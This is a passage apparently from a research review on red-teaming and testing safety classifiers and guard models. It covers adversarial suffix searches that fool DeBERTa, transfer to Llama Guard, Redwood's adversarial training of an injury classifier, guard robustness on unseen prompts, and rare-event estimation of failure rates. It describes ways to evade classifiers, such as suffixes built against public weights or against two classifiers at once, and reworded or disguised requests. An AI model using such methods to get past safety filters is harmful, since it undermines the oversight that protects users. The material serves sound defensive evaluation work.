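Averaging per token can distort the comparison because a tokeniser may split a rare character into several pieces. Once a model has seen the first piece, it can often predict the rest, and these easy predictions pull the average down. A random-mapping prompt of about 40 characters typically became more than 100 tokens, whereas a fluent prompt of about 200 characters became 47. Measuring per character removes this distortion, so Al-Lawati and colleagues used that measure for the main comparison.

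Predictable text is not always realistic, so even a better measure of perplexity would be an imperfect test of realism. The attack phrases that Song and colleagues found for sentence pairs had lower perplexity than genuine text, yet people judged them natural about half as often. Real prompts can also have high perplexity, because people make spelling mistakes, paste in code and mix languages. The filter flagged about 1% of real prompts by design. A search that excluded all high-perplexity text would miss any failures that depend on it.

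The search did not make the fluent prompts less natural. On four of six targets, the hits' length-adjusted token perplexities were about half to two-thirds those of the diffusion model's initial random samples, and on the other two there was little difference. In the image experiments, though, searches against better classifiers tended to produce less natural pictures. The text result may arise because these language models are more likely to ramble in reply to coherent text, so it might not hold for a safety classifier.

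The larger problem is that the diffusion model generated text without any instruction or topic, so its prompts resemble fragments of web pages more than requests to an assistant. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe this kind of text, not real user traffic, and that they did not ask people to judge the prompts. A generator trained on real user requests would more closely match a safety classifier's inputs, provided its training data included enough harmful requests.

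### Transfer to other classifiers

A failure shared by several classifiers is more likely to come from something in the input than from a quirk of one model. Leong tested this for suffixes using 22 prompts that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier. DeBERTa scored the prompts at about 0.01 where the suffix was intact. Llama Guard 3 gave the 22 prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for a set of harmless prompts.

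Leong concludes that the suffixes pushed Llama Guard's scores towards unsafe. But the 22 prompts were harmful before anyone added a suffix, so Llama Guard might have scored them just as highly without one. Comparing them with harmless prompts cannot separate the effect of the suffix from that of the request. The program had also cut off the suffixes of four prompts because they were too long. The experiment does show that most of the suffixes failed to fool the second classifier, since 18 of the 22 prompts scored above 0.5 when Leong rescored them.

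A larger test supports the narrower conclusion. None of 50 suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa brought Llama Guard's score below its threshold, which puts the true transfer rate below about 7% with 95% confidence. Some did lower the score, in one case from about 0.99 to 0.81, so the suffixes did not consistently make prompts look more dangerous.

The suffixes transferred poorly even to Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture as the DeBERTa classifier. Leong fine-tuned both on the same data. Leong's test raised an alarm whenever two classifiers disagreed more than they normally do on clean prompts. On the 49 suffixed prompts that DeBERTa passed, comparing it with Text-Moderation raised 46 alarms, and comparing it with Llama Guard raised 37. With random suffixes of the same length, the comparison with Llama Guard raised only six, presumably because random tokens rarely fool DeBERTa and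 the two classifiers then agree.

Leong also asked 20 general-purpose language models to rate the same 49 prompts for safety, with and without the suffixes. On average, the suffixes transferred poorly and made little difference to the scores. But in 59 of the 980 combinations of prompt and model, the score fell from 0.5 or higher to below 0.5, and one prompt got past eight of the models.

There is much less evidence about fluent prompts. Leong's rewriting search produced only one success to test, and GPT-4o-mini recognised it as harmful. The searches for hallucinations and overlong responses optimised prompts separately for each target. Several classifiers might well share errors that depend on the meaning of a request, but these experiments do not establish that they do.

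### Access to the target

Zou and colleagues' original suffix search uses gradients, so the attacker needs the target's weights. Fluent searches can work with less access. SECA needs only the probability that the target assigns to an answer, which some commercial services provide. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts SECA to open-ended answers and includes a version that needs only the target's text output. In that version, a second language model rates each answer for hallucination, and the search maximises that rating. Al-Lawati and colleagues needed only the length of the response.

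A safety classifier that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" gives less feedback than any of these. An outsider could run a suffix search on a different classifier and hope the suffix transfers, but Leong's test suggests this seldom works. An attacker who has the weights of two classifiers can search for a suffix that fools both. Leong tried this on two versions of one classifier, saved at different stages of training, and succeeded with 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially flagged.

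The operator's choice of classifier therefore affects which failures are likely in use. If the weights are public, attackers can prepare suffixes for that exact model and share them, so a perplexity filter or a second classifier becomes more valuable. Suffixes are harder to produce when the weights and scores are private, but anyone can still reword a request and try again.

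## Experiments that retrain a classifier on the failures found

If a search finds the kind of mistake a classifier makes in ordinary use, training the classifier on those mistakes should reduce how many it makes in use. Researchers can test this with adversarial training, in which they add the misclassified items to the training data with the correct labels and train the classifier again. Stutz and colleagues reduced test error this way on their drawn letters, where every image the search found was valid. Researchers more often measure whether the next attack takes longer or succeeds less often, but a classifier can improve on that measure without making fewer mistakes in use.

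### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured both effects in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a harmful item, and they chose a simple task. A language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and the classifier has to block the fourth sentence if it introduces an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also count, as does a sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed.

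Only about 2.4% of the model's sentences introduced an injury, so the team looked for training examples that were more likely to include one. One rule selected passages with the word "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". The team trained their first classifier, which had 304 million parameters, on 166,210 labelled snippets.

The team then collected failures in several rounds. Contractors first wrote snippets by hand that contained an injury but scored below 0.05. GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the team kept the versions that the classifier passed. Finally, contractors edited existing snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. A second language model supplied these replacements by predicting which words would fit the gap. This constrained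 the edits to plausible text only loosely, because contractors could also type whatever they liked.

During editing, a new word can fit its gap but leave a sentence that makes little sense. In one session, the original snippet had a character expecting to search over a hundred bodies in one building, and it scored 0.67. Nineteen minutes later, the edited snippet scored 0.0059, but the character was now "liable to have to go tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies".

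The rounds produced 18,910 training snippets in total. Each time the team added some, they removed an equal number of ordinary snippets to keep the training set the same size.

### The threshold and the results

The team could set a very strict threshold, because the language model can write another sentence whenever the classifier rejects one. They asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and chose the lowest threshold that did not noticeably reduce quality. The threshold was around 0.002, so the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. People preferred the filtered sentences in about 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

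Ziegler and colleagues tested four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, which they had not selected for injuries. Each classifier in the table was trained on the same data as the one above it, plus one more type of adversarial example. The last column shows an estimate of how often an injury would remain in the filtered output.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless sentences blocked | Injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs |
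|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| Handwritten examples added | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| Paraphrases added | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

The false-negative rate on ordinary samples was about 0.08% both before and after adversarial training.

Adversarial training made new failures harder to find. With the editing tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The last classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier versions. The rewrites that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so those versions already had most of its remaining weaknesses.

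### What lowered the ordinary error rate

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the model's sentences introduced an injury. The first classifier cut this to about 0.003% before any adversarial training, and Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to its strict threshold. After adversarial training, the estimate was 0.002%, but the final classifier's 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 0.0056%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

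Redwood Research judged the project more harshly in a later post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. They wrote that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate and that egregious failures remained. They also regretted the positive tone of their first announcement.

Two missed injuries are too few to detect a modest improvement. If adversarial training had halved the error rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen only from two to one. However, other results in the paper make a large undetected benefit unlikely. At thresholds up to 0.1, where the classifiers missed many more injuries, they still performed about equally well on ordinary snippets. The individual misses also suggest that little had changed. Both the first and last classifiers missed a sentence about a character's "past life", which implies a death. The last classifier caught the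 first one's other miss, a brief mention of somebody who had died, but missed a sentence telling a character that he "didn't look so good" the last time.

At the strict threshold, the first classifier blocked about ten harmless sentences for every injury it caught. This is acceptable when a language model can generate another sentence, and an operator could filter a chatbot's replies in the same way. Such a strict threshold would not work for screening users' requests, because an operator can't block a quarter of harmless requests and ask people to send different ones.

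The classifier had not learned much from the contractors' examples, so the experiment does not prove that those examples were unlike ordinary failures. Redwood Research found that the classifier, with a cut-off of 0.5, scored more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although about two-thirds contained an injury. The team suspected that failures took longer to find partly because the classifier had learned to flag text that looked edited, based on its style alone.

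The contractors' examples were also mostly borderline. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged them to choose subtle injuries. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test examples but only 0.4% of ordinary ones. Redwood thought training on more blatant failures might have worked better.

The classifier did have blatant failures. After publication, one of the researchers used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a character's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The injury is indisputable, but a fan-fiction model would be very unlikely to write the sentence, because it then turns into a list of patrol vehicles and spying equipment.

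### Training on realistic and unrealistic examples

Realistic failures usually take more work to find than unrealistic ones, so training on unrealistic ones would save effort if it gave the same protection. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of training in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. The researchers trained some classifiers on unrealistic adversarial examples and others on realistic ones, then attacked them all with a realistic method.

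For text, the unrealistic method changes individual characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic method replaces words with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". The team tested classifiers of film reviews, news articles and offensive tweets. The tweet classifier is the closest of the three to a safety classifier.

The botnet detectors search records of network traffic for signs of a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers. The realistic attack keeps those records consistent. For example, when it changes the number of packets, it also changes the total number of bytes. The unrealistic attack, a standard gradient method called PGD, changes each number without regard to the others, and none of its examples satisfied the consistency rules.

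For malware, the realistic attack edits actual Windows programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. This takes about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD, which changes only the numerical description of a program. The altered description may not match any working program.

The table gives the share of items that each classifier labelled correctly under the realistic attack.

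| Classifier | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples therefore gave full protection for botnet traffic, some for tweets and almost none for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the text classifiers for up to four times as long on misspelled examples and quadrupled the number of unrealistic malware examples, but neither change closed the gap.

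To explain the differences, they compared the directions in which the two attacks moved each item. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions were the same, and 0 means they were at right angles. The average similarity for the botnet data was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks relied heavily on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A classifier that learned to resist changes to this feature under one attack was also protected against the other.

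For malware, the cosine similarity was only 0.39. The realistic attack also moved programs about 2,000 times further, relative to the distance from the original program to the nearest harmless one. It changed many features that describe which system functions a program uses, whereas one of the unrealistic methods changed only features related to byte frequencies. All of that method's examples satisfied written rules about which combinations of features were allowed, but training on them gave no protection, so satisfying such rules does not ensure that a search explores the right region.

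Direction alone does not explain the text results. The misspelled and synonym-replaced texts had cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets measured, about as high as for botnets, yet retraining on the misspellings gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the synonym attack covered more of the space. By their measure, its examples were 72% more spread out for positive film reviews. Their explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to only a few cases after seeing the results.

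Training classifiers to resist realistic attacks did not generally reduce their errors on unaltered items. After training on realistic examples, accuracy on these items fell from 81.0% to 78.5% for offensive tweets and from 83.7% to 80.5% for film reviews, but rose slightly for malware, from 90.6% to 91.2%. One botnet detector became worse at separating botnet traffic from normal traffic, as the chance that it ranked a random botnet item above a normal one fell from 80% to 72%.

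Even the examples described as realistic may not resemble what people write. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024) surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing text attacks are impractical where humans check the text. Few reviewers would write "Faintly executed comedy" or "pKorly executed comedy", although the first is easier to read.

### Perturbing the classifier's own activations

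Adversarial training normally needs examples of failures, so it can miss kinds of failure that nobody has found. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) train a model without searching for inputs that make it fail. They run an ordinary example partway through the model, alter the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next), and train the model to give the right answer despite the change.

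Let A be the layers before this point and B the layers after it. For an example x with label y, the training minimises

max L(B(A(x) + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

averaged over the training data. L is the model's loss, and ε limits the size of the change. A gradient search finds a harmful δ, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

Latent adversarial training alters the target model's own activations, which are its "latent space" here. Unlike a search through a generator's latent space, it doesn't produce an image or text that a person can check, and some of the altered activations may not correspond to any possible input. It is therefore a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the search need not produce a real input, and it cannot give an operator a list of on-manifold failures.

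Casper and colleagues argue that this freedom is useful because a model's activations represent concepts more compactly than its inputs do. A small change to the activations may therefore cause a failure that would be hard to cause by editing words or pixels. To keep the changes reasonable, they limit each activation to the range seen in the current batch of examples.

They tested the method on Redwood's injury data, using the same type of classifier and making the changes at the third of its 24 layers. For comparison, they trained other classifiers while changing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. Neither method used adversarial text in training. They then tested the classifiers on ordinary snippets and on the examples that people had written to fool Redwood's classifiers.

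Stronger perturbations can make a classifier more resistant to attack but worse at its ordinary task, so the comparison covered the whole range of trade-offs. By this measure, the improvement from altering the hidden layer was only 1.1% greater than the improvement from altering the embeddings. The benefit was clearest for classifiers that balanced resistance to attack with ordinary performance.

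The gain was much larger for an ImageNet classifier tested against 18 kinds of attack it had not trained on. Latent training improved its range of trade-offs by 68% more than training on pixel changes did. Training on pixel changes often made the classifier more vulnerable to the other attacks, so fixing one kind of failure can make others worse. However, the results depend on which layer the method alters, and Casper and colleagues chose layers that gave good results on both ordinary and adversarial data. They also found it difficult to choose ε in a principled way, because nobody can see what a given change to the activations means.

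### Guard models on new prompts

Developers train guard models on large collections of harmful prompts and known attacks. If this teaches a guard to recognise harm in general, it should also do well on attacks written after its training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards, without retraining them, on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study.

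Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard with the best overall accuracy, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points, but it classified just 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

These gaps are partly due to the test sets. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score much better on the public set. Young's accuracy figures can be used to estimate the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how each guard handled the ten harmless new prompts.

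| Guard model | Gap in accuracy | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 38 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 7 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The three guards that did best on public prompts caught far fewer of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B did about equally badly on both, and its 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts.

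The best guards may have seen some of the public prompts in training, or learned to recognise their style. But the new prompts also test something different, since many describe a professional situation and never mention harm directly. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. Either a real vendor or an impostor could send this message, and a guard that sees only the text can't tell which. Young acknowledges that the gap does not prove the training data was contaminated, and that prompts written for the study may favour attacks the researcher expected to succeed.

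*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme gap for a ProtectAI detector. On a test that overlapped with public data, the detector had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and the share of positives caught. On 200 unseen prompts it scored zero, meaning that it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes the fall to memorisation. But ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injection, and the 200 prompts came from a collection of harmful and harmless requests. A harmful request need not contain an injection, so part of the fall may come from the change of task.

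### Retraining a guard model

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained a version of Qwen3Guard on attacks tailored to it. In each round, a program disguises harmful and harmless prompts to try to make the current guard misclassify them, without changing what the user wants. The guard then trains on the original and disguised prompts, and the program searches for new disguises that work against the updated guard.

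The resulting guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine test collections, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for the next best guard tested. It passed nearly all the ordinary harmless prompts in six collections. It did less well on harmless prompts chosen because guards tend to flag them, passing 97.6% in one collection and 80.0% in another. The other guards passed fewer prompts in both.

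Training on harmless prompts greatly affected the number of false positives. Qi and colleagues trained one version without disguising the harmless prompts and another without any harmless prompts. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each version let through in the harder of the two collections and in PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Training | Harder harmless prompts passed | PIQA questions passed |
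|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.0% | 98.8% |
| Harmless prompts not disguised | 59.0% | 81.5% |
| No harmless prompts | 25.0% | 58.2% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full method. A researcher who measured only false negatives would have preferred them, even though the last one flagged two in five questions about everyday tasks. Retraining only on missed harmful prompts can therefore have much the same effect as a stricter threshold.

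Updating the attacks also helped. When Qi and colleagues trained a guard on a fixed set of disguised prompts instead, it caught fewer of the harmful test prompts (89.6%). The Redwood team similarly thought they should have retrained their classifier far more often while collecting examples. Repeated training also made Qi and colleagues' guard better at catching kinds of disguise it had not been trained on. The share of these prompts that got past it fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end.

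This is better evidence than the Redwood project that retraining can reduce errors on prompts the search did not produce. But it does not show how much of the improvement came from the failures found, because the guard also trained on additional undisguised prompts. Qi and colleagues compared it with four variants that had a matched training budget, but none of them trained on those additional prompts alone. The improvement also may not carry over to new prompts. All nine harmful test collections are public, and in Young's test Qwen3Guard did well on public prompts but missed most of the new ones.

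## Statistical estimates of how often a failure occurs

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search keeps whatever makes the target's answer worse, so the failures it finds do not show how often such failures happen. Rare-event methods also steer towards failures, but they track how strongly they have steered and correct the final estimate for it. Engineers have used one such method, subset simulation, for more than two decades to estimate how likely a structure is to fail.

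Most of the studies below estimate how often a language model rambles, produces a particular word or writes something toxic. None of them measures how often a safety classifier misses harmful items.

### What direct sampling can establish

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw inputs at random from the reference distribution and count the failures. If a tester draws 200,000 independent inputs, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, where p is the failure rate. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.000015, so a tester who finds no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5 in 100,000. For n draws without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

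This may not be very reassuring, because a system that receives a million inputs a day from the same distribution could still fail 15 times a day. The limit is weaker for false negatives, because only the harmful items in the test count towards it. Even a classifier that caught all 2,447 injuries in Redwood Research's test could have had a false-negative rate of 0.12%.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more draws than putting a limit on it. With n draws and a failure rate of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires around 100 failures. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of draws needed at about ten million.

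### Subset simulation in RareTrap

Subset simulation replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. A response can reach 20,000 tokens only if it passes 1,000 and 5,000 on the way. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a response that passes 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those responses passes 5,000, and one in ten of those reaches 20,000. The overall probability is one in 1,000, but a tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample.

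Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues built RareTrap, the attack discussed earlier, to estimate how often random prompts cause a response of at least 20,000 tokens (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026).

1. The program draws 1,000 latent vectors, each consisting of 200 independent standard normal numbers. A fixed random mapping turns each vector into a prompt of 40 tokens.
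2. It sends each prompt to the target model and counts the tokens in the response. This count is the severity score.
3. It keeps the 100 vectors with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the first threshold, which a random prompt reaches with a probability of about 0.1.
4. It takes nine small random steps from each of the 100 vectors, which brings the sample back to 1,000. Every vector in the new sample meets the threshold.
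5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with higher and higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the current sample reaches 20,000 tokens.

If the program has completed k thresholds and n of the N vectors in the last sample reach 20,000 tokens, the estimate is

p ≈ 0.1ᵏ × n/N.

Step 4 distinguishes this method from an ordinary search. The program proposes a small random change to each latent number. It always accepts a change towards zero, and it accepts a change from z to z′ away from zero with probability exp(−(z′² − z²)/2). For example, a move from 1 to 2 has a 22% chance of acceptance. The program then sends the new prompt to the target. If the response falls below the threshold, the program returns to the old vector and counts it again. It treats all responses above the threshold the same.

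With enough steps, the sample follows the original normal distribution, restricted to vectors that meet the threshold, so unusual vectors aren't overrepresented. In the earlier example of a classifier that errs when z₁ is below −4.75, a gradient search finds the error directly but doesn't estimate its probability. Subset simulation would find the error after five or six thresholds and estimate its probability at about one in a million.

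Suppose that RareTrap completes three levels at 0.1 each, and that 370 of the 1,000 vectors in the last sample reach 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.00037, or about one prompt in 2,700. This takes 3,700 queries, with 1,000 at the start and 900 for each of the three new samples. The same number of direct draws would produce 1.4 failures on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

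The run for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, with thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens and a final estimate of 0.000335. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% at the last level, because the sampling favoured prompts that got through. The estimate therefore applies to the model and filter together.

### Accuracy of the estimates

The last sample in that run contained 335 vectors that reached the limit. Many must be repeats, because the program counts the old vector again whenever it rejects a step, and Al-Lawati and colleagues list only 57 prompts that reached the limit among the run's 3,700. The estimate is therefore less certain than one based on 335 independent failures.

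Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. In every case, its average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered, so RareTrap's accuracy for the rarest events is unchecked. Tied scores can also bias the estimate. In one test of Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and the researchers give no estimate for that test.

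Subset simulation can be wrong even when the failure is fairly common. Wang and colleagues used it to estimate how often random changes to a handwritten digit alter a classifier's answer. A standard version estimated an average of 0.96%, while a million direct samples per digit gave 0.40%. They attribute this error to a badly chosen threshold. Their own version scores each image by its closeness to known failures in a learned representation, and its average was almost identical to the one from direct sampling.

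They also prove that, under their assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the probability it is meant to measure. This limits overestimates, but an operator deciding whether a classifier is safe to use will usually worry more about an estimate that is too low.

### The same models with different prompts

When Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced RareTrap's random mapping with a diffusion language model, both the prompts and the probability estimates changed. The table shows the estimated number of overlong responses per 10,000 prompts.

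| Target model | Random mapping | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3,850 | 4,650 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,600 | 117 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 904 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 182 | 1,150 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 163 | 0.1 or fewer |
| GPT-5.4 | 131 | 46 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 37 |

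On gibberish produced by the random mapping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 40 times less likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to produce an overlong response. On broken English produced by the diffusion model, the two models' rates were within a factor of 1.6 of each other, and their confidence intervals overlapped. A buyer who compared the models only on gibberish would think Claude much safer, even though there was no clear difference on the broken English.

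Both comparisons can be correct, because a failure rate depends on the distribution of prompts:

p = Σ P(x) · fail(x),

where P(x) is the probability of prompt x under the reference distribution, and fail(x) is 1 if the prompt causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Changing the generator changes P(x) and leaves fail(x) alone, so neither column is the "real" failure rate.

Chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences. Each random-mapping estimate comes from a single run, but the estimates with the diffusion model stayed within a factor of 1.5 across three runs for seven of the ten targets. The safety filter might explain part of the change for Claude. If the blocked prompts would otherwise have caused overlong responses as often as the other prompts did, removing the filter would have raised the random-mapping estimate less than fourfold, whereas the estimate with the diffusion model was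 11 times higher than the random-mapping one.

Smaller changes to the prompts also affect the estimates. The random mapping picks its tokens using another model's token embeddings. Nemotron-Nano-9B's estimated failure rate rose from 0.9% to 54.5% when Eshra and colleagues used its own embeddings instead of those of a small Qwen model. For Qwen3-14B, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens lowered the estimate from 1.0% to 0.09%, and it is hard to say how long a gibberish prompt should be.

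Eshra and colleagues therefore tell readers to treat these figures as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They suggest using the figures to compare models on the same prompts or to check whether a fix has made a failure rarer.

A small change in real traffic could matter just as much. Suppose 99% of the prompts sent to Olmo-3 resembled the diffusion model's output and 1% resembled the random mapping's gibberish. In every 10,000 prompts, the gibberish would cause about 1.6 overlong responses and the rest would cause at most 0.1. A test that excluded the gibberish as unrealistic would miss nearly all the failures.

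### Rare words and importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2025) studied a simpler event in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random sequences of tokens to language models with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The models were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs, which gave reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion. The estimation methods used far fewer inputs.

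Some of their methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution Q that makes the failure more common, then weights each failure to undo the distortion:

p ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] · fail(xᵢ).

A failing input that Q produces 1,000 times more often than P does counts as a thousandth of a failure. This weighting gives the right answer on average if Q can produce every failing input that P can. If Q almost never produces an important group of failures, most runs will miss the group and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will include one of its members with a very large weight. A list of failures from an ordinary search can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find each one.

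Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded internal activation of the model into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n observations into n² combinations. It assumes that the two parts vary independently.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a relative of subset simulation that moves through the model's activations, was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The spread of the errors across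 tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1,000.

Which method counts as best depends on how a scoring rule penalises errors. Let q be the true probability and p the estimate. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1,

which penalises an estimate that is ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so they had to adjust the estimates before scoring them, and the adjustment used the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When the two counted about equally, their own method did best on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates counted for much more, quadratic logit decomposition won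 because it tends to err on the high side.

An operator of a safety classifier might prefer a method that overestimates how often failures occur to one that underestimates it. An estimate of zero is especially easy to misread, since it may only mean that the method found no failures. The reference values are also imprecise. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four failures, so the "true" value is uncertain by about half.

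### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

A language model that samples its words at random can also fail on one run and not on the next, even with the same prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) estimates how often a rare event of this kind happens. The method generates many responses in parallel and gives each an equal weight. It pauses at intervals and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, while keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the event.

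Sorting the responses badly makes the estimate noisier, but it remains correct on average. In the main test, a small model continued a children's story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Direct sampling of about a million stories put the probability of a toxic one at 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 stories per run, the averages over 40 runs for three versions of the method differed from this figure by 1.0% to 4.3%. Two competing methods were off by 10.5% and 34.7%.

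These percentages overstate the method's precision. The spread between single runs was larger than the estimate, so the average of 40 runs still had a standard error of at least a quarter of the estimate. The reference figure is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so it is uncertain by a similar amount. By Liu and colleagues' own measure of efficiency, the three versions needed from half as many samples as direct sampling to about the same number.

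In another test, with jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were between 13.9% and 25.6%. The failures in that test had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which are high enough to estimate by direct sampling.

If the definition of the event changes, a tester using the method can score the old responses again and still get an unbiased estimate. This could save a lot of sampling in safety work, because operators change their policies from time to time. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, three versions of their method had errors of 1% to 2%, while the two competing methods, which had concentrated on the original definition, were off by about 60%.

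Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the language model until it often produced the event, sampled from the copy, and used importance sampling to correct for the retraining. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, an estimate needed only 128 samples after the retraining. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the reference value. That is imprecise, but it would be enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in ten million runs from one that happens once in ten billion. The retraining needs a signal that rewards every way the event can happen. If the signal omits one, the estimate may be too low even though the samples look consistent.

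### Forecasts for larger numbers of queries

Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than a test contains. For each test query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with sample size.

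Suppose one query in ten has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 100 has one above 10⁻⁶. If the pattern continues, one in 1,000 will exceed 10⁻⁴ and one in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻². A test of 100 queries would almost certainly show no failure, but 10,000 queries would typically include one that causes a failure about once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to transformed probabilities, but the reasoning is the same. They tested such forecasts over up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

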